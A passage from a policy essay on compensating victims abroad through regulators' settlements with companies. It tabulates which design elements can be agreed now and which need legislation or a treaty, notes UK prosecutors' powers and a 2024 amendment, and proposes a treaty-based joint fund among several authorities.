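A single regulator could include many of these parts in its next settlement if the company agreed, which it might do in exchange for a smaller penalty or fewer lawsuits abroad. The rest would need legislation or a treaty.

| Part of the design | Possible now, by agreement | Needs legislation or a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility by harm | A fund without a residence test, if the regulator may compensate people abroad | A power to compensate victims, for regulators that lack one |
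| Compensation first | A smaller penalty in return for refunds | A rule that courts must put compensation first |
| Separate representatives | A coordinator who speaks for people abroad | A right for victims to be heard before a settlement |
| Limits on releases | Refunds without a release | Common rules on when a settlement binds people abroad |
| File of findings | A public statement of facts that the company may not contradict | A set weight for the file in foreign courts |
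| Payment from records | Automatic refunds with an independent supervisor | A duty to pay automatically whenever records allow it |
| Fixed sums | A scale of payments in a negotiated fund | Fixed damages that courts can award |
| Paused time limits | The company's promise not to rely on expired deadlines | An automatic pause during foreign investigations |
| Security | A deposit from the company under investigation | Insurance or deposits from all foreign providers |

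British prosecutors have more freedom than most regulators. They can seek compensation as a term of an agreement to suspend a prosecution, under the UK government's *General Principles to compensate overseas victims* (2024), which repeat the 2018 commitment. But Parliament has been slow to go further. When Garnier proposed an amendment on compensation for overseas victims in early 2024, the government restated its commitment and pointed to a future anti-corruption strategy, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Background briefing roundtable on victim compensation* (2024).

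A treaty would be most useful when several countries pursue the same company. If three authorities each demanded $300 million from the company in the example, it could not pay half of the total, and the fastest authority might take most of the money for its own residents. A treaty could make one authority responsible for a joint fund, let the others check its terms, and require equal treatment wherever victims live, as the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents does for its members. Governments would have to accept that a foreign authority might decide how much their citizens receive. Two or three regulators that already share evidence could try this with a single company first, using a written agreement between themselves and a settlement the company signs with each of them.
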